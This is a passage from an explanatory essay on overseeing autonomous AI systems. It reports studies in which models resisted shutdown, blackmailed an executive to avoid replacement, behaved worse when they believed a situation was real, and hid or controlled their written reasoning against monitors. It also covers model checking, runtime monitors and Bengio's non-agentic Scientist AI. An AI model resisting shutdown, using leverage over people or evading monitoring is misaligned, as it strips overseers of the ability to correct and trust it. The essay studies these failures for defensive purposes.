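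Palisade then tested more models and many wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). The highest rate of resistance in any condition was 97%. Clearer instructions reduced resistance considerably but didn't eliminate it in every model. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the resistance, but probably not all of it.

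Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) had each model handle email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and said it knew of no such case in real use. Some of the models may therefore have been continuing what looked like a story. In a separate test, however, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested, which suggests that this model behaved worse when it treated the situation as real. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research of this kind with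 the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which striking anecdotes and too few controls led scientists to read too much into what they saw.

The dispute over motives affects the choice of remedy. If the cause is ambiguity, developers can tell the models that a shutdown takes priority over the task. If the models have learned in training to get around obstacles to finishing a task, clearer instructions will help less, and developers will have to change what they reward. In either case, Palisade's models could disable the shutdown mechanism only because it was on a computer they controlled. The owner of an agent that runs overnight can avoid that mistake by keeping the shutdown switch, and the permission to change it, on a machine the agent can't reach.

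## Inspecting and verifying an autonomous system

An off switch that an agent can't reach helps only if somebody knows when to press it. Supporters of cognitive architectures argue that their designs have an advantage here because people can read what the agent knows and why it acted. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, for instance, Sifakis (2026) wants agents to keep their goals, norms and knowledge in an explicit store that people can examine.

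### Three records of one decision

Suppose the delivery robot cuts through the lobby and hits the child behind the pillar. An engineer who investigates will find different things depending on the robot's design.

| Record | What she might see | Did it produce the action? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | "Lobby clear" in working memory, and the rule that proposed crossing | Yes | Why "lobby clear" was in memory, if a neural network put it there |
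| Written reasoning | "The lobby looks empty, so crossing saves time" | Partly: later tokens depend on it, but also on computation the model never wrote down | Any influence the model didn't mention |
| Learned vector | A list of a thousand numbers | Yes | Nothing, but she can't read it |

The rule trace is the most useful of these because it shows an engineer the rule that selected the action. But larger programs are harder to read. TacAir-Soar's 8,000 rules form about 32 million pairs that might interact, too many for an engineer to check by eye.

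She can train a small extra network, called a probe, to estimate one quantity from the numbers in the vector, such as the distance to the nearest person. A probe finds only what she thought to look for, and it can also detect information in the vector that the planner didn't use.

Written reasoning resembles a rule trace but is less closely tied to the action. It can still be revealing, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, because training rewards the final answer and doesn't directly supervise the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

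### What written reasoning can omit

Researchers can test how much a model's reasoning reveals by changing something in the prompt, confirming that the change affects the answers, and checking whether a second model can detect the influence from the reasoning alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes this as one of three kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one such test, on a set of health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a rationale that looked independent of the change. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

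Overall, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes empty. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

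That question needed little reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. In one test, a sensitive monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all of its sabotage attempts. In most of these tests, researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. So there is good evidence that Astra's reasoning is a less reliable record than Sol's, but not that Astra routinely conceals its motives.

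### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the number of layers a token passes through in sequence, called the depth, limits how much the model can work out before it has to output a token. A looped model sends the token through some of its layers several times.

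A model with 60 layers has to write at least 100 tokens while solving a problem that needs 6,000 steps in strict sequence. If it runs 30 of its layers three times, its depth rises to 120 and it needs only 50 tokens. If it runs them 200 times, its depth is 6,030, and it could solve the problem without writing anything.

OpenAI's new reasoning technique alarmed many safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His colleague Buck Shlegeris, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), didn't know whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor, but feared that OpenAI could now increase the looping enormously. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried mainly that other companies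 would copy the technique and take it further.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. In the example above, a factor of two is the difference between 100 tokens and 50. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, added that looping hides computation only in the way that adding ordinary layers does, so a bigger model would have the same effect.

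These are good replies to the claim that Astra reasons in secret, but they don't answer the worry about precedent. Pachocki also conceded much of the critics' larger point. In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he called monitoring of written reasoning fragile and "unfortunately trending in a negative direction", though not because of changes in architecture. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons:

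- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, which developers have to supervise.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But extra depth would more directly affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and Astra has also improved a great deal at this. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Pachocki attributes this improvement to pretraining, but outsiders couldn't check his explanation when the dispute broke out because OpenAI hadn't yet described the architecture in detail.

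Yann LeCun's planner would do all of its reasoning in vectors, so by the critics' standard it would be worse than Astra. The reasoning of an architecture with memory, goals and planning can still be harder to read than a chatbot's.

### Proving what an agent will choose

A computer may be able to check 32 million pairs of rules, which is too many for a person to read. In model checking, a program explores every state that a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property.

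Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied it to belief-desire-intention agents. They argue that the most important thing to establish is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. For the delivery robot, one such property is that whenever it crosses the lobby, it believes the lobby is clear:

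$$\Box\,\big(A_{\text{robot}}\,\text{cross} \Rightarrow B_{\text{robot}}\,\text{clear}\big)$$

The box means "at every moment", A marks an action, and B marks a belief. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) lists these operators and others for intentions and perceptions.

Suppose the robot's program has two rules. If it believes the lobby is clear, it forms the intention to cross. If it has that intention, it crosses. The sensors can report "clear" or "not clear" at any time. The checker starts with a robot that has neither the belief nor the intention and follows every branch:

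1. The sensors report "clear", so the robot believes the lobby is clear.
2. The robot forms the intention to cross.
3. The sensors report "not clear", so the robot drops the belief but keeps the intention.
4. The robot crosses, which breaks the property.

The checker prints this sequence, and the programmer adds "and the lobby is still clear" to the second rule. A tester could easily miss the fault, because it appears only when somebody enters the lobby between two particular steps. Two yes-or-no facts allow four states, and each further fact doubles the number, so 20 facts allow about a million.

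Dennis and colleagues tried the method on software for satellites that fly in formation. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and can contact a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to make many decisions without people. The software had already gone through simulation and physical testing, but model checking still found cases that its plans didn't cover, such as a thruster that reported a fault again after the agent had fixed it.

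The simplest check covered 33 states and took ten seconds on a laptop. It showed that if the agent gets a plan when it asks for one, and carrying out a plan always leads it to believe it has arrived, then it will eventually believe it is holding its place in the formation. The researchers also tried to prove a stronger property that allowed for repairable faults in all three thrusters. The model became too large to build in reasonable time, so they allowed for faults in only one thruster.

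*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same approach for robots in dangerous places. One advantage is that the checker works on the agent's actual code before the agent runs, so checking doesn't slow it down.

### Why the proof stops at belief

A robot proven to cross the lobby only when it believes the lobby is clear can still hit a child. If its camera misses her, the robot may cross because it wrongly believes the lobby is clear, and doing so is consistent with the proof.

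Engineers have to add assumptions to get from what a system believes to what is true. In another example, Dennis and colleagues verified a rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. The checker proved that the robot will visit every square unless it believes it has seen somebody. To conclude that it will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays put. If the person can move, the proof fails. Dennis and colleagues rightly consider it an advantage that these assumptions are explicit, because an engineer can then test the camera separately.

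Nobody can verify a large language model's decisions in this way. Sifakis explains that there is a precise account of how each step of conventional software changes its state, but no comparable account of a neural network's behaviour. People can, however, verify the program around the model by treating the model's output like a sensor report that might contain anything. For the calendar agent, a checker could prove a limited property, that no request to delete an appointment gets through without the owner's approval, whatever the model outputs.

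### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also pair a system they can't verify with a simpler one they can. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks how close it is to a set limit. If the machine gets too close, a simple, verified controller takes over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". F-16 fighters have a system of this type that rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

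The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. For a robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and braking at a rate a, the distance it needs is:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 2 metres a second, with a tenth of a second to react and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, 0.2 while it reacts and 1 while it brakes. If the monitor brakes whenever an obstacle is that close, it doesn't matter how the main controller chose the route.

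This works for an aircraft because instruments measure height and speed, physics determines the point of no return, and climbing with level wings is nearly always safe. A calendar agent told to "keep my week in order" has none of these. No instrument measures how close it is to offending a client, and an email can't be stopped once it is sent. Stopping the agent isn't always safe, since halting halfway through moving three meetings may leave two of them at the same time.

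*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) instead proposes an agent that calculates the likely consequences of its options while running and uses the results to choose. That could help with less clear-cut goals, but the calculation relies on a model of the surroundings, so a fact missing from the model would lead to errors in both the check and the agent's choice.

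### Judging what an agent knows

Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking, thinks even perfect observation of behaviour would not be enough. He distinguishes behavioural properties, which people can judge from a system's inputs and outputs, from cognitive ones, which concern what the system knows and how it uses that knowledge to decide.

Sifakis's main example is a driving test. An examiner assumes that a human learner who passes understands traffic rules and other drivers' intentions, but an AI that passes has shown only that its outputs were right during the test. Sifakis also cites experiments in which AI drivers handled a hard situation but failed an easier version of it, so an AI that gets through a busy junction may fail at the same junction with fewer cars. Engineers can measure how much of an ordinary program's code their tests have run, but nobody has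 a useful equivalent for the situations a car might meet.

Knowledge also changes how people should interpret a failure. Sifakis defines an agent x as dishonest if it asserts something while its own store records that it is false:

$$\text{says}(x, p) \,\land\, \text{knows}(x, \neg p)$$

"Knows" here means only that the store contains the statement, which may be wrong. By this definition, the false tip to the Philadelphia police was dishonest only if the model represented it as false. If the model instead represented the form as part of an exercise, the developers would have a different fault to fix, and they couldn't tell from its behaviour alone which had happened.

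*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) similarly calls for falsifiability and virtuous behaviour, as well as competence, in AI systems that people rely on for knowledge.

Sifakis makes a strong case that knowledge matters for diagnosis. He is less convincing when he concludes that nobody should deploy a system where trust is essential until it also meets the cognitive requirements. He calls the assessment of these properties an open problem, and his paper reports no agent assessed this way. He is right that a machine that can't perform a forbidden action hasn't shown that it understands the prohibition. But a robot with working brakes protects a child in a lobby just as well if it understands nothing, so understanding matters most where nobody can build a physical safeguard.

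His explicit store would make inspection easier, though he admits it wouldn't guarantee that the contents are correct or that the agent obeys the norms in it. It would help least if a neural network made the decisions and the store merely accompanied them, since the store could then omit the real reasons, as written reasoning does.

### Guarantees relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a more ambitious programme, which would extend guarantees from an agent's choices to their effects. It requires three components:

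- a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier that produces evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model

The evidence can be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure, roughly:

$$P(\text{specification violated} \mid \text{world model}) \le \varepsilon$$

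The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should be cautious where it is uncertain. In the lobby, it could include a hypothetical person behind every pillar, half a metre from the robot's path. With the braking figures above, the verifier would then limit the robot to about 1.2 metres a second near pillars. This improves on a guardrail cost because the child is safe even though the camera can't see her.

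But she is safe only if she stands still. If the world model includes the possibility that she runs, she could collide with a parked robot, and whoever writes the specification has to decide whether that counts as a violation. These questions are manageable for a robot in a lobby. They are harder for the calendar agent, because its world model would have to predict how people react to its emails, and its specification would have to define a harmful reaction. Even for physical systems, sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct", according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

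Critics have also objected that proofs about complex systems would take too much work. This objection is much weaker now that AI models have begun to write millions of lines of computer-checked proof. The main obstacles now are bad world models and incomplete specifications, which a proof can't correct.

The programme doesn't particularly favour cognitive architectures. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a method in which an AI system turns part of what it has learned into verified code. An unreadable model could write a short, readable controller for the robot, and the verifier would check only the controller. The method works only for knowledge that somebody can write down. A physicist can program a method for steering a rocket, to use the document's example, but not the way she recognises her mother.

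### When the system keeps learning

All of these methods examine a system at a single point in time. If the robot later compiles a new rule through chunking or updates its network's weights, the engineers have only tested the earlier version. A language agent can also change when it adds a line to its memory file.

Very high reliability is hard to show by testing alone. Sifakis says that safety-critical systems must typically fail no more than about once in 100 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 million hours of testing without a failure, which would take a thousand robots running day and night 34 years. Strictly speaking, they would have to start again after any change to the software.

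Findings about language models have gone out of date much faster. OpenAI published an article called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but Astra struggles much less. Its control increased during reinforcement learning, so a test early in that training would have given false reassurance about the finished model.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the system between releases. Developers train a copy on the experience the system has collected, test the copy, and then replace the original, which they keep in case something goes wrong. This gives up the constant adaptation that Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed want, and a robot may keep making a mistake for weeks after collecting the data needed to correct it.

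Developers can also restrict what learning can change. In Soar, for example, a robot's fixed rule against crossing an occupied lobby would still apply whatever preferences the robot learned later. But if the robot learned a rule that the lobby is always clear on Sundays, it would cross in front of a Sunday visitor despite the prohibition, because it believed nobody was there. New rules that create beliefs therefore need more checking than new rules that rank options.

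For a small rule-based agent, developers could rerun the model checker before each new rule takes effect. Dennis and colleagues' method already requires a new check when someone changes the agent's program, and a ten-second check causes little delay. Rechecking wouldn't be practical for the model with three thrusters, which was too large to check even once. After changing a network's weights, developers can repeat their tests, but they can't prove that nothing else has changed.

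A monitor that doesn't learn avoids much of this difficulty. The robot's braking distance stays the same whatever the robot learns about lobbies, as long as its brakes, sensors and load don't change. The calendar agent's owner has no formula like the one for braking distance, but she can set the agent's permissions in software it can't modify, and retest the agent whenever its model or memory changes.

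## Capable systems without goals of their own

Peter Voss considers it a defect that language models wait for a prompt. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, would keep that passivity and extend it by building systems that don't pursue anything. Off switches, guardrail costs and proofs about an agent's choices are all meant for systems that have goals.

### What counts as non-agentic

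In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts: affordances (what a system can do in the world), intelligence, and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Each part comes in degrees, and they think people could lose control of a system only if it has all three.

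This suggests defining a system as non-agentic if its outputs depend only on the question, the evidence and its starting assumptions, and not on any preference about what those outputs will cause. Such a system may predict the effects of its outputs, as long as it doesn't favour any of them.

A weather forecasting model can be capable without having goals of its own. It may run every six hours without a request, but it has no preference for rain or sunshine. It would have one if its makers doubled the weight on rain because viewers complain more about surprise showers. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that a classifier has a preference if it artificially gives one class twice the weight of another.

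A theorem prover is harder to classify. It searches for a proof much as a chess program searches for a win, and Bengio and colleagues count the chess program as goal-directed, so strictly the prover is goal-directed too. It's harmless as long as it can only take steps in a proof, but if it could also rent more computers, doing so would help it reach its goal.

An ordinary chatbot isn't free of goals either, even though it responds only when prompted. According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed. But developers then train it on people's approval, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs.

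### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues call their proposed non-agentic system Scientist AI. Its world model forms explanations of the data, written as statements about causes and effects. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and gives the probability that the answer is right.

The world model doesn't settle on one explanation. It weights each theory T by how simple it is and how well it fits the data D, and the inference machine averages over them. The paper describes this in words, but in symbols it is roughly:

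$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\,P(D \mid T) \qquad\qquad P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

L(T) is the length of the theory in bits, X is the question and Y is the answer. Nobody could list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. It can train on examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but playing well requires a large network.

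Two other features are meant to keep the system from having goals of its own. First, it treats most text as evidence that somebody wrote it, and infers separately whether what the text says is true. If a novel contains the line "I must not be switched off", the system has to explain why the author wrote it, rather than learn to write similar lines. Second, the inference machine keeps no memory between questions.

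Such a system could still help with research by estimating which experiment would best distinguish between two theories. People could then run that experiment. The system's other main use is to check agents.

Suppose the delivery robot wants to cut through the lobby. Its camera shows nobody, but its microphone picks up a squeak. Scientist AI considers two explanations:

| Explanation | Prior weight | Chance of this squeak | Share of belief | Chance of a collision |
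|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trolley wheel | 1 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 0.001 |
| A child behind the pillar | 1/8 (three more bits) | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.3 |

The estimated chance of harm is 2/3 × 0.001 + 1/3 × 0.3, or about 10%. If the threshold is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action and the robot has to propose another route. A system that relied only on the more likely explanation would have estimated 0.1% and let the robot cross.

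The guardrail would average over possible meanings of an instruction as well as possible facts. "Don't hurt anyone" might cover only collisions, or it might also cover startling a child into the path of a cleaning machine. Bengio and colleagues would block an action that is too likely to violate any plausible reading of the instruction.

A fixed threshold works badly when waiting is dangerous too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore compare acting with abstaining, and block the action if:

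$$\log\frac{p_{\text{act}}}{1-p_{\text{act}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{1-p_{\text{abstain}}} > \alpha$$

If crossing carries a 10% risk and waiting carries a 0.1% risk, the difference in log-odds is 4.7. If the robot is blocking a fire exit and waiting carries a 9% risk, the difference is only 0.12. With α set to 1, the guardrail would stop the robot from crossing in the first case and allow it in the second.

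The guardrail can still be wrong, and an agent that searches through hundreds of plans is likely to find one that the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That is demanding, because the non-agentic system has to keep up with the best agents in the world. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer among several, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

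### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA.

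Its main result is a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The central requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never reward or select a predictor for what its answers lead to. They can't even choose between two saved versions by checking which was more accurate after release, because that could favour a version whose answers made the world easier to predict.

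The theorem in the 2026 safety case then limits the chance of getting a dangerous predictor at any point in training:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

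Nobody has measured either number for a real system, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking they are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together. If a plan needed 20 of them, and each arose by chance one time in ten, all 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ tries. But this assumes the errors are independent. If a predictor had wrongly learned that a certain virus was harmless, that one error might produce all 20 reassurances. The predictor would not need memory for this, because every answer comes from the same weights.

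Bengio and colleagues acknowledge much of what the theorem leaves out, including honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model) and agents built on top of the predictor. They also set out requirements for converting ordinary text into "somebody claimed this" form, but don't provide a finished algorithm. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

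LawZero's reported experiments used other developers' language models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could easily identify the sentence during which researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. One of these, dropout, is common in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. These results are useful evidence of a hazard, but they don't test the proposed remedy.

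LawZero's research page listed no results from a working Scientist AI as of late November 2026. The organisation plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The 2025 paper proposed fine-tuning an existing language model as a short-term guardrail. If LawZero does that, the safety case won't cover the product, because the original model will already have learned to imitate people and seek approval.

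### Cognitive emulation

*An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London company Conjecture, proposes another way to avoid autonomous agents. It describes systems that follow the steps a person would take, in language that users can read and edit. Developers would split a job into parts, use ordinary software where they could, and train small models for specific steps. A person would stay involved in the process.

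One program might list the appointments on the calendar and another find the overlaps. A small model would then estimate which appointment is easier to move, and the owner would approve the change. If the system chose to move the dentist appointment for a bad reason, she could find the step responsible and correct it.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. Conjecture would limit intelligence as well. It says its systems would be less powerful than a superintelligence by design, and hopes the main remaining danger would be people misusing them.

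The introduction reports no tests. In June 2026, Conjecture's *Redefining AI Safety* still described the company as "building" cognitive emulation, again without reporting results. Another difficulty is that splitting a job into steps doesn't make the intuitive steps explicit. In the calendar example, the model that judges which appointment is easier to move may be as unreadable as any other network, even if everything around it is clear.

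### Tools and agents

People have argued about this choice since well before language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building advanced AI as a tool, like a map program that shows the best route but doesn't drive the car. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay that agents would outcompete tools. A tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice, while an agent acts at once and can choose the experience it learns from.

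The commercial part of Branwen's prediction has held up. Companies now sell agents that do whole freelance projects, and a customer who wants the work done has little use for a probability that it would go well. Bengio and colleagues agree in the 2025 paper that competition favours agents. They call for international coordination, and offer the guardrail in case coordination fails. That is a sensible fallback, but it would mean accepting powerful agents whose goals might be wrong and depending on the guardrail for safety.

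It isn't clear how much ability a system loses by having no goals. The language models behind the proofs of 2026 learned partly from rewards, and the LawZero design itself puts any agency needed for creative thought in separate code that people can audit.

Another objection to that separation is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent. This takes only a short control loop that queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action and adds the result to the next query. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger and propose that a second copy of Scientist AI should screen queries and answers, backed by security and law. These measures work only while a responsible operator controls the system, because somebody who stole the weights could leave out the second copy. The loop could also produce instrumental goals, such as staying switched on. Still,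 an agent made this way has an advantage over one with trained-in goals, because its goal is in the query, where people can read it, and the predictor has no goal of preserving it.

Even without a loop, a prediction can change the outcome it describes. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail. A forecast of 2% would keep depositors calm, and 2% of such banks would fail, while a forecast of 90% would cause a panic, and 90% would fail. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor gives, and a hidden preference could decide it.

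One remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has a single answer, but it may not be the one depositors need. The 2026 paper instead proposes that the predictor work out the effect of each possible announcement, and that separate code choose, by published criteria, among the announcements that would still be accurate after being made. Somebody still has to prefer the calm outcome, but that preference would be written in code that a regulator can inspect.

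The hardest objection is that training might produce goals that nobody intended. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that coordinated this year "toward goals nobody had specified". A predictor is also a large network that nobody fully understands. The 2025 paper replies that a theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe, and that ten extra bits cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Scheming would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions.

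The argument that unwanted goals are unlikely because they take extra bits to describe has two weaknesses. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour must already represent planning and deception, so it might need few extra bits to use them for an aim of its own. The bit count also covers only the theories, but a goal could form in the weights of the network that evaluates them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that a goal could form there, and they rely on consequence-invariant training to make this unlikely. That seems a better argument, because the training removes a known cause of unwanted goals and the argument doesn't have to assume that such goals are complicated.

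### Two burdens of proof

The designer of a non-agentic system has to show that it has no goals, which no finite set of tests can establish. If a system does have goals, its designer has to show instead that they are right, including in situations nobody has thought of.

The second task is still more manageable in one respect, because the designer can define a correct result without first settling what people value. For example, developers could ask for the probability that last year's rainfall in Lyon exceeded 900 millimetres, then repeat the question with a note that the predictor will be replaced if it answers above 50%. The answer can't affect last year's rain, so both numbers should be the same. A drop from 60% to 45% would reveal a preference. Matching numbers would be weaker evidence that it has none, since the predictor might have recognised the test or favour something the test didn't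 involve.

Using the predictor as a guardrail brings back part of the first burden. People have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, and the agent behind the guardrail still has goals that may be wrong. The designer would have to show that the predictor has no goals and that it recognises the harms people care about, including in the unusual plans an agent is most likely to find.
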